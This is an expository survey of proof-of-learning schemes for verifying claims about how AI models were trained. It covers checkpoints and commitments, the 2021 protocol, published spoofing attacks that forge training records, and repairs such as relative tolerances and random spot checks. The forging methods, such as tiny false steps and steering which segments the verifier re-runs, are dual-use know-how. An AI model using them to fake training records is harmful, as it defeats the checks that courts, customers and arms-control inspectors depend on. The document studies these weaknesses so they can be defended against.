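# Broken proof-of-learning schemes and the verification of AI training claims

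## What a claim about AI training is and how it could be checked

Proof-of-learning is a scheme for checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer keeps a record of the training run and gives it to an outside party, who repeats parts of the run and compares the results with the record. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the scheme to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check that hired computers did the training they were hired for. Other researchers soon published ways to make false records that would pass. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then presented methods that took less computation and worked more reliably. All seven authors from the 2021 paper worked on this one, along with one new co-author.

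A cryptographic proof rests on a mathematical argument that a cheater has almost no chance of passing off a false statement as true, as long as certain well-studied problems stay hard to solve. Proof-of-learning is not a proof in this sense. Jia and colleagues knowingly relied on experiments and a conjecture instead, because cryptographic methods could not handle large neural networks.

Researchers have since built other tools for verifying training, including cryptographic proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, gives their long-term goal as verifiable claims about the data, constraints and computation behind a model. Proof-of-learning was published and then broken, which raises the question of whether the newer tools can be trusted. A government considering a treaty to limit AI development will want to know whether anyone could detect cheating, and a broken scheme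 with "proof" in its name is an obvious reason for doubt.

### How training works

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is a very long list of numbers called weights, together with fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for useful values of those numbers. It usually starts from random ones. At each step the developer's computers take a small portion of the training data, called a batch, run it through the model and measure how far the outputs are from the right answers. They then work out, for every weight, which direction of change would shrink the error, and move the weight a little that way. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, slightly simplified, one step is

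Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L

Here Wᵢ is all the weights after step i, and L is the average error on the batch. The gradient ∇L lists how steeply that error rises or falls with each weight, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. Most developers now use refinements of this rule, but a training run is still essentially the same update repeated with a fresh batch each time. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so nobody can carry out step 500 without the weights from step 499.

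Training involves many repeated steps. Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with the data, code and intermediate versions, which makes its training unusually easy to describe. The model with 32 billion weights went through 656,000 steps in its first stage of training alone, according to the list of saved versions in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). Each step used about 8.4 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

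A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights at one moment of training. Developers save checkpoints anyway, so that they do not lose the whole run in a crash. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, which developers need in order to resume a run exactly where it stopped.

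The developer releases or sells the final set of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone how they were produced. They don't record who trained them or when, so a thief who copies the file has the same weights as the developer who spent months training them. Knowing the initial weights as well would not reveal the steps in between because, as Jia and colleagues point out, many different sequences of steps can connect the same start and end. Statistical tests can sometimes suggest whether a particular text was in the training data, but they don't provide a history of the run. A developer who wants others to believe its account has to supply something besides the model.

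### Four kinds of claim

A training claim is a statement by a developer about how it made a model. Four kinds come up in the literature:

- "I trained this model." A company finds a copy of its model on a rival's servers and has to convince a court that the rival did not build it.
- "I spent at least this much computation." A cloud provider bills a customer for a month of training, and the customer wants to know that the training took place.
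- "I used this data and no other." A laboratory reports a high exam score and says that its model never saw the questions in training.
- "I stayed under this limit." A state that has signed an arms-control agreement on AI declares that no laboratory on its territory has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Jia and colleagues designed their scheme for ownership disputes and outsourced computation. *OVIG* (2026) addresses the second use, in which a cloud provider trains a model for a customer. The customer publishes the task in full, the provider trains the model and commits to a record of the training, and a committee re-runs randomly chosen parts. The provider is paid only if all of those parts pass.

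Claims about data have drawn more attention lately, partly because researchers have stopped trusting one another's results. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system meant to verify both claims that a developer used a given piece of data and claims that it did not. Regulators also have reasons to want to know what a model was trained on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) give the example of texts on how to write software that exploits security holes. They also discuss arms control, where countries building militarily significant systems may not believe each other's declarations and so cannot agree on limits.

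These claims need to be kept separate, because a record that settles a dispute over ownership may be useless to an arms inspector. They are easy to confuse when they are all called "verifying training". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical problems, rightly lists the verification of training data, the verification of computing workloads and proof-of-learning as separate entries.

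### Transcripts, commitments and what a check should guarantee

The party that makes a training claim is the prover, and the party that checks it is the verifier. A verifier might be a court, a customer, a regulator or a foreign inspectorate. The prover hands over a training transcript, which consists of the checkpoints, the data used between them, the settings and the code. A false transcript that passes the verifier's checks is a spoof.

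For example, a developer might declare a run of 1,000 steps and hand over 11 checkpoints, one from the start and one after every 100 steps. The checkpoints divide the run into ten segments, and the transcript lists the batches for each segment in order. The verifier can load the checkpoint from step 300, run 100 steps on the batches listed for that segment, and check whether the result agrees with the checkpoint recorded at step 400. It doesn't need to repeat the first 300 steps, because the checkpoint holds their result.

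If the developer doesn't want to share its data immediately, it can publish a commitment, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data at a given time without revealing it. Changing even one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and finding a second dataset with the same fingerprint is computationally infeasible. If the developer later has to open its files, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the published one. The developer can commit to weights in the same way. In the example, fingerprints of all 11 checkpoints and all ten batches of segment data, at the usual 32 bytes each, take up less than a kilobyte.

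A commitment is useful mainly for controlling the order in which the parties learn things. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model's weights before an auditor picks the test material, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. But a commitment is not evidence that the committed record is true, because a developer can fingerprint an invented transcript as easily as a real one.

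Whatever the verifier does with the transcript, the procedure can go wrong in two directions, and cryptographers have a word for avoiding each. Completeness is the guarantee that honest provers pass. Soundness is the guarantee that false claims fail, except with a small stated probability. Choi and colleagues write both as probabilities:

- the verifier accepts a true record with probability at least 1 − δ₁;
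- the verifier rejects a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half. Liu and Sharma are stricter and require the chance of rejecting an honest claim to be zero.

In the 1,000-step example, suppose that the developer invented one of the ten segments and that re-running it would expose the invention. A verifier that re-runs two segments at random will miss the false one 80 percent of the time. If the developer invented five segments, the verifier will miss all of them only about 22 percent of the time. The strength of the check therefore depends on how much the verifier re-runs and how much a cheating developer had to invent. Completeness is a separate difficulty, because graphics processors introduce tiny numerical differences between runs, and a verifier that insisted on an exact match would reject honest developers.

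The arithmetic above also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. Soundness in the strict sense must hold for every false record that a cheat could feasibly produce, including those nobody has thought of yet. The evidence for proof-of-learning was much weaker, since it came from trying a handful of attacks and seeing them fail. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own tools, which they call "not provably robust".

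### Why the verifier cannot simply run everything again

The obvious check is to repeat the whole run from the first checkpoint, applying the declared batches in the declared order, and see whether it produces the declared model. Jia and colleagues call this duplicated execution and describe it as the simplest scheme for verifying a computation. It would be sensible for 1,000 steps on a small model.

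Checking a claim by repeating the whole training run stops being sensible quite early as models grow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, Nvidia processors that are standard in AI data centres. The paper puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The main stage of training alone used about 1.05 million chip-hours and 1,423 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). A verifier repeating the run would have to pay for nearly all of that again, even though Olmo 3 is a modest model.

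For the other end of the scale, the research group Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI and the largest training run in its summary of known runs. It also finds that the computation behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. To turn operations into money, Epoch AI divides them by the number a chip really performs in an hour and multiplies by the hourly price:

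cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Repeating a run of Grok 4's size on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take some 350 million chip-hours, assuming the chips average 40 percent of that peak. At the same $2 an hour, it would cost about $700 million. A verifier with 100,000 chips would need nearly five months. This rough estimate fits the chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's database and shows the most expensive runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

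Re-running the training once might be tolerable in a grave dispute, but it is unworkable as a routine check. Choi and colleagues observe that a government checking every developer this way would have to use as much computation as all the developers combined. The verifier would also need the developers' data and code, which companies will be reluctant to give to a regulator and states will be reluctant to give to a rival. And because small numerical differences build up over a long run, the verifier would not arrive at exactly the declared weights even if the developer had been honest.

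A usable check must therefore take far less computation than the training it checks. One approach is to re-run a few segments of the training and argue that cheating would have left traces in them. Another is to have the developer do extra computation to produce a cryptographic proof that the verifier can check quickly. Liang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe a cryptographic proof of the full training process as "prohibitively expensive" for models of the type behind today's chatbots. In 2021 such proofs were even less practical, and Jia and colleagues chose to re-run segments.

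## Proof-of-learning, the 2021 protocol and its security claim

Re-running segments of a transcript is useful only if a cheater cannot, with little computation, prepare segments that re-run correctly. Jia and colleagues thought ordinary training already made this hard. A training run passes through thousands of intermediate sets of weights, and small random effects in the hardware and software make each run's sequence different. Only the party that did the training has seen that sequence, so a thief who copies the finished model has the final weights but must fabricate the earlier ones.

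Proof-of-learning is partly inspired by proof-of-work, the kind of puzzle behind Bitcoin, which takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check. In proof-of-learning the work is the training itself, so the only extra task for an honest developer is keeping records.

### The intended uses and the assumed attacker

In the ownership disputes that Jia and colleagues had in mind, the prover is the developer. In their version of outsourced training, a model's owner splits the work among many computers that it doesn't control, some of which may return wrong results because of a fault or sabotage. Each of these computers is a prover, and the owner checks its work. Neither use involves a state that hides a training run from inspectors, and the paper does not discuss treaties. The scheme also would not stop a rival from querying a model thousands of times and training an imitation on the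 answers, because the imitation would have a real training history of its own.

The paper assumes that the attacker has the final weights and the whole training dataset, can alter that dataset, and knows the model's architecture, the error measure and the other training settings. The attacker does not know the random elements of the original run, which are the starting weights, the order of the batches and the noise in the hardware. The paper also assumes that the verifier is honest.

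Jia and colleagues then state what they want as a comparison of average costs:

cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of spoofing

The right-hand inequality is the security claim, and it must hold for every strategy other than honest training. If someone steals a model and then does as much work as the owner did to produce a passing record, the paper does not count this as a break, because the thief has gained nothing from the theft. Almost all of the paper's security analysis concerns a thief who already holds the finished model. It gives much less attention to a lazy contractor, who has no finished model to work back from.

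### What the developer records

The record has four parts, which the paper writes as (W, I, H, A):

- W holds the checkpoints, one for every k steps of training.
- I lists which items of the dataset went into each batch.
- H holds a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch.
- A holds the settings, such as the learning rate, the architecture and the exact update rule.

The developer adds to these lists while training as usual. After training, it encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief therefore can't copy the record or claim to have published it first.

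A developer that keeps its data private for now must still publish the data's fingerprints with the record. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could publish invented checkpoints and later search for data that seemed to connect them.

### How the verifier checks it

Suppose that the verifier has decrypted the record. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and Q is the number of segments that the verifier is willing to re-run in each epoch. The check then goes as follows:

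1. Test whether the starting weights look like fresh random numbers.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch, pick the Q segments with the largest movements.
4. For each of these, confirm that the data matches its fingerprints, load the checkpoint at the start and re-run the k steps.
5. Compare the result with the next recorded checkpoint, and reject the whole record if any comparison fails.

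The test of the starting weights stops a thief from presenting a nearly finished model as the beginning of a run. Developers draw starting weights from a few well-known random distributions, and a standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether each layer's weights fit the declared distribution. Training quickly spoils the fit. In the paper's experiments, one model failed the test after seven steps on average and the other after a single step, when both were still performing little better than guessing.

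Many developers start from an existing model instead of random weights. They then need a valid record for that model too, and for any model before it. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, record those steps honestly and claim that the run's random starting weights happened to be good.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest movements because honest training usually proceeds in small ones, while a forger who takes shortcuts is likely to leave a jump somewhere. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) reported in a blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, that checking the largest one or two steps per epoch was enough to expose the spoofs they had tried. Researchers still re-run segments, but they do not always choose them this way. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) draws segments at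 random after the developer has committed to the checkpoints.

### Setting the tolerance

The comparison in the last step uses the reproduction error, the distance between the recorded checkpoint and the one that the verifier gets. Writing W′ for the verifier's weights and δ for the tolerance, the verifier accepts a segment if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance, such as the ordinary straight-line distance extended to as many dimensions as the model has weights.

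The tolerance has to lie between two values. It must be larger than any error that hardware noise causes in an honest record. It must also be smaller than the distance between two models that different people trained independently, with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders. The paper calls this reference distance d_ref, and the condition is

largest honest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

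If δ came close to d_ref, the verifier would accept an unrelated model as a match. The researchers set δ to about a hundredth of d_ref, according to their blog post. The paper also suggests that the law could set acceptable values.

The lower limit is strict because an honest developer has to pass every comparison. With 200 epochs and one segment from each, a developer with a 99.9 percent chance of passing each comparison would have only an 82 percent chance of passing them all.

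To see whether there was room between the limits, Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers of a standard type called ResNet. ResNet-20 learned to sort photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into 10 classes. The larger ResNet-50 learned the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later explained that the researchers created the records on one machine and verified them on another. The table gives the largest reproduction errors as a fraction of d_ref, using straight-line distance.

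| What the verifier re-ran | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with software settings that reduce randomness | 0.569 | 0.816 |

When a verifier reproduces one step at a time, the error is at most a few thousandths of d_ref. But a verifier who repeated the whole run from the same weights, using the same batches in the same order, ended up almost as far from the recorded model as someone who had trained a model independently. The software settings reduced the error only for the smaller model, where they also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

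The verifier therefore has to work in short segments. More noise builds up over longer segments, so the verifier must accept a larger tolerance, which also makes forgery easier. For this reason, Fang and colleagues insist that the verifier, not the prover, should choose the segment length k.

### Storage and verification costs

With E epochs of S steps each, the developer stores E × S ÷ k copies of the weights. The verifier re-runs E × Q × k steps, which is a fraction Q × k ÷ S of the training. Using longer segments (larger k) reduces storage but increases the verifier's computation.

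The next table applies these formulas to the ResNet-20 run, with one segment checked per epoch. The model has about 270,000 weights, so a checkpoint takes roughly half a megabyte at two bytes per weight. The last column uses another formula from the paper to give the expected share of the dataset that the verifier will need.

| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Storage | Training that the verifier repeats | Data that the verifier sees |
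|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 GB | 0.3% | 40% |
| 12 | 3.5 GB | 3% | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.4 GB | 26% | nearly all |
| 390 | 0.1 GB | 100% | all |

Jia and colleagues found that with the customary one checkpoint per epoch, the reproduction error on CIFAR-10 stayed well below its level for a whole run. A developer could then keep a record without any extra storage. But at that setting each epoch has only one segment, so a verifier who checks a segment from every epoch re-runs the entire training. The scheme can save storage for the developer or computation for the verifier, but not both at once. Even the lightest check exposes 40 percent of the training data (last column), which is a problem for anyone whose data is confidential.

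Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps in the first stage of training Olmo 3, a large language model, would take about 420 terabytes of storage. Developers of such models often go through most of their text only once, so checking one or two segments per epoch would leave nearly the whole run unchecked. A verifier would need another way to decide how much to re-run.

### Four kinds of spoof

Jia and colleagues considered four ways in which an attacker might get a false record past the verifier:

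- Retraining-based spoofing: the attacker recreates the owner's record exactly.
- Stochastic spoofing: the attacker finds a different record that leads to the same final weights, in which every step is a real training step.
- Structurally correct spoofing: the attacker produces a record in the right format that contains false steps and passes anyway.
- Distillation-based spoofing: the attacker alters the stolen model slightly, keeps its performance and produces a valid record for the altered version.

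Their case against exact recreation rests on a theorem about entropy, a measure of how many possibilities remain open. They model a training step as the usual update plus a random term z for the noise:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L + zₜ

Once the current weights, the batch and the settings are fixed, z is the only thing left to chance. If the noise at each step is independent of the noise at every other step and follows the same distribution, each step adds the same amount of entropy. For a run of T steps from a fixed start,

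entropy of the path = T × entropy of z

Entropy is a logarithm, so when it grows in proportion to the number of steps, the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If the noise added only one coin flip per step, a 78,000-step run would have 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible paths. An attacker has practically no chance of reproducing the owner's path by retraining.

The theorem holds under its assumption about the noise, but an attacker doesn't need the owner's exact training path. Any record within the tolerance passes verification, and the theorem gives no lower limit on the computation needed to find one.

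### Running training backwards

An attacker who has the final weights might try to work back from them, finding the weights one step earlier, then one step before that, until the result could pass for a random start. To undo a single step, the attacker has to solve

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

for the unknown Wₜ₋₁. The difficulty is that the gradient depends on the very weights that the attacker is looking for. Nobody knows a formula for the solution in a deep network, so the attacker has to guess, compute the gradient at the guess and improve it. Even one guess takes a gradient computation, which is most of the work in a training step. Undoing a step therefore costs at least as much as taking one.

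In a second theorem, Jia and colleagues proved that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one. They suspected that it has strictly more, because several earlier states could lead to the same weights, but left the proof to future work.

The 2021 paper acknowledges a gap in its argument about how much computation a forgery requires. The argument sets a minimum for each step, so a forger could save computation by inventing a history with fewer, larger steps. The paper's only evidence against this is experimental. The experiments undid 50 training steps on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, at various learning rates, and each was repeated 35 times. At learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error grew quickly after a few steps, so the larger steps did not give a valid record. The method also needed at least ten times as many gradient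 computations as training did.

They also undid 50 training steps on the two ResNets. The reproduction errors were 0.048 of d_ref on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps. With a tolerance of one hundredth of d_ref, the verifier would reject both forgeries, although the one for the larger model, on CIFAR-100, would exceed the tolerance only slightly. The weights the attacker reached also failed the test for random initialization.

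Jia and colleagues' main claim is therefore a conjecture that undoing a training run with numerical equation-solving methods always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. Even if true, the conjecture covers only attackers who use those methods.

### Joining two records and steering towards the stolen model

An attacker can also work forwards. Jia and colleagues tried a forgery that joins two genuine training records. They trained a new model from random weights for a while, then trained the stolen model for one more epoch, and presented the two runs as one. Every step was real except the jump from the new model to the stolen one.

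That jump was about as long as d_ref and far larger than any honest update, so a verifier who checked the largest update in each epoch would catch it. Checking the same number of randomly chosen steps would have given only a 1 in 390 chance of catching it.

The verifier's success depends on the attacker leaving the jump as the largest update in its epoch. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who knows Q could make Q real updates in every epoch with a very large learning rate, and the verifier would then check only those. They suggested a larger Q, some random checks or periodic tests of the model's performance, but did not report testing these remedies. Fang and colleagues later showed that an attacker can steer the verifier towards updates of the attacker's choice.

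The attacker could also avoid the jump by pulling the new model gradually towards the stolen one, using a penalty added to the training error that grows with the remaining distance between them. But the verifier re-runs the steps with a training method from an accepted list, and no method on the list includes a penalty that refers to the final weights. The attacker could instead try to hide the pull in altered training data. Jia and colleagues argued that the penalty does not depend on the data, so its gradient does not show how to alter the data, and that searching without a gradient took far more computation than training. This rules out one way to tamper with the data, but later attackers used others.

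The protocol defended against altered versions of a stolen model mainly by testing whether the starting weights looked random. An attacker can remove some of a model's weights with little computation and without hurting its performance, but the altered model does not look like a random start. The attacker still needs a training path that leads to it from random-looking weights.

### The two jobs of the check

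Fang and colleagues later divided the check into two tasks, one of which is to tell real training steps from false ones. This depends on how well the verifier understands the noise, since false steps can fall within the tolerance, and on whether it re-runs the segments that contain them.

The protocol must also ensure that inventing a training history afterwards takes a lot of computation, even for someone who holds the finished model. This property is called precedence, and better re-running cannot provide it. Suppose an attacker found a way to construct, with little computation, a path of real training steps from random weights to a stolen model. Every segment would re-run correctly, even on a machine with no noise, so the verifier would find no false step. Jia and colleagues relied on their conjecture to rule this out. Whether the conjecture can be proved is a separate problem from whether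 the verifier can recognise a false step.

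## Noise tolerance and spot checks, and why false records passed

The researchers who broke proof-of-learning attacked the verifier's check. They did not run training backwards, and they left the 2021 conjecture about doing so unchallenged. The check relied on two assumptions that proved false. The verifier used one fixed tolerance for every comparison, which assumes that a false step misses its checkpoint by more than hardware noise would. It also re-ran only the largest updates, which assumes that a cheat can't keep the false steps out of that group.

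### What a fixed tolerance accepts

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01. An honest developer records a segment in which the weights moved a distance of 1. The verifier re-runs it, ends up 0.005 away from the recorded checkpoint, and accepts the segment.

Another prover submits a segment in which the weights supposedly moved only 0.001. The verifier re-runs it with the settings in the transcript, which the prover chose and which make every step tiny, whatever the data. If the re-run moves the weights by 0.002, the two end points can be at most 0.003 apart, even if the movements point in opposite directions, so the verifier accepts this segment too. The error was half a percent of the claimed movement in the honest segment and could be 300 percent in the false one, but the protocol never compares the error with the movement.

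A single false step of length 0.001 doesn't get a thief very far, but many such steps can add up. The verifier starts each re-run from the recorded checkpoint, not from where its previous re-run ended, so it accepts up to one tolerance of error in every segment. The 2021 experiments had 78,000 steps, which makes 780 segments with a checkpoint every 100 steps. If the tolerance is a hundredth of d_ref, the distance between two independently trained models, the verifier can accept a total error of 7.8 d_ref, far more than a false record needs to get from one model to an unrelated one.

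More frequent checkpoints make this worse. With a checkpoint after every step, the tolerance per segment for the smaller model could fall to about 0.001 d_ref, but with 78,000 segments the total tolerance would rise to 78 d_ref.

Jia and colleagues assumed the noise followed the same distribution at every step, which Fang and colleagues call an oversimplification. Errors in reproducing honest training are usually larger early on and shrink as the model converges. A tolerance wide enough for the early steps is therefore too wide for the later ones.

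### The first published spoofs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, August 2021) described the first published attack. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered very slightly to make a model misjudge it. The researchers altered training images in a similar way, so that re-running a false segment would end close enough to the recorded checkpoint to pass.

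Zhang and colleagues first tried to reach the stolen model in a single step after some real training, but this failed. On the CIFAR-10 images, the false record had a reproduction error of 0.28 of d_ref, compared with 0.03 for an honest record, and took about as long to produce as honest training. Fang and colleagues later wrote that nobody had evaluated this approach, although Zhang's paper reports these results. Fang's team could not make it work either, and they suggest that one small image, with 3,072 pixel values, offers too little control over a model with 270,000 weights. This is only an intuition, since a batch of 128 such images has more pixel values than the model has weights.

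The successful approaches exploited the fixed tolerance by placing the false checkpoints close together and altering the images so that the re-run steps were very small. The table gives the number of steps for which Zhang and colleagues found a spoof would pass and take less time than training.

| Model and images | Steps in the honest run | Spoof, altering one batch at a time | Spoof, altering a segment's batches together |
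|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes from ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

Using fewer steps left the checkpoints too far apart and made the errors too large, while using more made the spoof take longer than honest training. The researchers argue that a verifier could not catch these spoofs by demanding a minimum number of steps. That is plausible for the ImageNet classes, where a spoof could have almost as many steps as the honest run, but the CIFAR spoofs had less than a tenth as many.

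Some of the protocol's other safeguards also failed. Jia and colleagues had suggested testing the accuracy of the intermediate models, but the false checkpoints improved along much the same curve as real ones. The test of the starting weights missed weights that were unusually close to the stolen model's, because it checks how often each value occurs, not where in the network it occurs. The altered images looked unchanged to the eye, and the spoofs worked even when the attacker used images that the owner had never trained on.

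### Cheaper spoofs that survive a full re-run

In a May 2022 blog post, Fang and colleagues objected to parts of this work. Zhang's team had saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, although the verifier is supposed to choose that interval. When Fang's team used an interval of 10 steps on CIFAR-100, the attack failed. Even the honest records in Zhang's charts had errors about ten times smaller than those in the 2021 experiments, which suggested that Zhang's team had created and checked the records on the same machine.

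A shorter interval allows a smaller tolerance, so the altered images have to make the re-run steps even smaller. This is difficult because training software adds small values to some calculations for numerical stability, which gives a step some length even when the model's prediction is already right.

The blog post concluded that the problems were "easily addressed" if attackers had no access to the training data. The team's paper, first published later that year, showed this was too optimistic. Fang and colleagues produced spoofs that needed neither the owner's training data nor a particular checkpoint interval. The spoofs exploited the weakness in the worked example by keeping both the recorded step and the re-run step far smaller than the tolerance.

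The researchers tested these spoofs against the most thorough verifier possible, which re-runs every segment. They set the tolerance at 0.008 of d_ref, and the errors stayed far below it on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. More re-running could not have helped, because every comparison had the same fault. A smaller fixed tolerance could not have helped either, because a forger can always claim smaller steps, while hardware noise limits how small the tolerance can be.

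Fang and colleagues measure how much computation a spoof takes, in forward passes. A forward pass runs one batch through the model to get its outputs. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as two more passes, so an honest training step takes the equivalent of about three. In the table, k is the number of steps between checkpoints and n is the number of rounds spent adjusting the images. The last column uses k = 100 and n = 10, the number of rounds Zhang's team reported.

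| Method | Forward passes per segment | With k = 100 and n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 3k | 300 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one batch at a time | at least (43n + 1)k | 43,100 |
| Zhang and colleagues, batches together | at least 43n + 1 | 431 |
| Fang and colleagues | at most 1 | 1 |

The earlier spoofs could use more computation per segment than honest training because they had far fewer segments, but the two groups' estimates of the total disagree. By Fang's count, a 1,000-step spoof made one batch at a time would take 431,000 forward passes, while the whole honest run takes 234,000. Zhang's team assumed that adjusting the images took much less computation, and the times they measured were shorter than for training. This disagreement doesn't affect the newer spoofs, because a false record with all 780 segments would take at most 780 forward passes, or about a third of one percent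 of the honest run.

### Comparing the error with the size of the step

A natural repair is to judge the error against the distance that the weights moved. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested using smaller tolerances later in training, but pointed out that an attacker could respond by taking smaller steps there. Fang and colleagues proposed scaling the tolerance for each step separately. If g is the recorded movement and g′ the movement in the re-run, the verifier accepts when

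‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

The double bars stand for length, and the verifier chooses the number α. The researchers used α = 1, so the error must be smaller than the shorter of the two movements.

In the earlier example, the honest step had a length of 1 and an error of 0.005, so it passes easily. The false step had a recorded length of 0.001 and a re-run length of 0.002. If the two movements are at right angles, their end points are about 0.0022 apart, which is more than 0.001, so the verifier rejects the segment. The forger would gain nothing by making both movements a thousand times smaller, because the tolerance would shrink by the same factor.

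The new rule also tests direction. With α = 1, the angle between the two movements has to be less than 60 degrees. Unrelated movements would almost always fail, because in a space with 270,000 dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle apart. The rule tests direction because honest hardware noise presumably leaves it mostly intact. If the noise often reversed updates, training would make the model worse instead of better.

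The scaled tolerance rejected both kinds of spoof known at the time, Zhang's and the new one. An honest developer might also take very small steps, so Fang and colleagues tested the tolerance on a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. The model passed in all five runs.

They could not show that their rule was the best possible. They did prove, under mild conditions on the noise, that there is a smallest tolerance that achieves any required rate of accepting honest steps, and a largest tolerance that respects any limit on accepting false ones. If the smallest is above the largest, no tolerance meets both requirements. Nobody knows how to calculate either figure for a real training run, because the noise depends on the machine and the software. The paper also leaves open whether an attacker could get past even the best possible rule.

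Later experiments show that a relative tolerance can still be loose. Nguyen and colleagues, who built the SciCheck system, divide the error by the distance the weights move in the re-run. If a forger copies the same checkpoint to both ends of a segment, the recorded weights don't move and the error is exactly 1. The verifier sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in its own honest segments. For one type of image model, this gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the run. One segment passed although the developer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

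The precision of the arithmetic matters too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a dishonest cloud provider could hide harmful changes within the rounding error. It presents AFTUNE, a system that checks both fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the model's later use. When a model answered queries in a common 16-bit number format, rounding errors could hide changes large enough to alter its answers. A 32-bit format made those errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, too small to hide such changes.

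The results for training were better, even with 16-bit numbers. A provider who wanted to plant hidden behaviour in the weights had to change them by far more than the rounding error. But in AFTUNE the customer supplies the data and fixes the settings in advance, so the provider can't choose settings that make the re-run steps tiny. The tests covered tampering with such a run, so they provide little evidence about whether the scheme would catch a thief who invents a whole run.

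### A rule that tells the prover what to change

Jia and colleagues had warned that an attacker who knew Q, the number of updates checked in each epoch, could supply that many large real updates so that the false ones would go unchecked. Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5. The verifier picked the real updates every time and found nothing wrong. With a checkpoint after every step, five updates are about 1.3 percent of a 390-step epoch.

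A verifier who re-ran more segments than the attacker expected would have reached the false ones. Keeping Q secret might therefore help, but the scheme would then depend on nobody guessing or leaking a small number.

The researchers also say that a reliable rule would have to pick a group of updates that includes an invalid one whenever the record contains one. Ranking updates by size can't guarantee this because it doesn't account for how updates depend on one another. Finding such a group that is smaller than the whole record would require knowing which steps were essential to reaching the final model, which is an unsolved problem in research on training methods.

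### Random checks after a commitment

The verifier can avoid the problem by choosing at random, after the prover has committed to the entire record. The prover then has to decide which steps to falsify without knowing which ones the verifier will re-run. Jin and colleagues give the approximate chance of catching at least one false step as

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

where p is the share of steps that the verifier re-runs and m is the number of false steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, so all m of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵐ.

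| False steps (m) | Chance of detection when p = 1% | Chance of detection when p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | almost 100% |

The same formula applies when m is the number of false segments. A thief who invents all 780 segments of a run has less than one chance in 2,000 of escaping a one percent check, but a developer who falsifies a single segment will usually go undetected.

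These figures assume that a false step always fails when the verifier re-runs it. If it fails only with probability r, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − pr)ᵐ. Under the fixed tolerance, r was practically zero for the spoofs with tiny steps, so the chance of detection was also practically zero, no matter how many segments the verifier drew.

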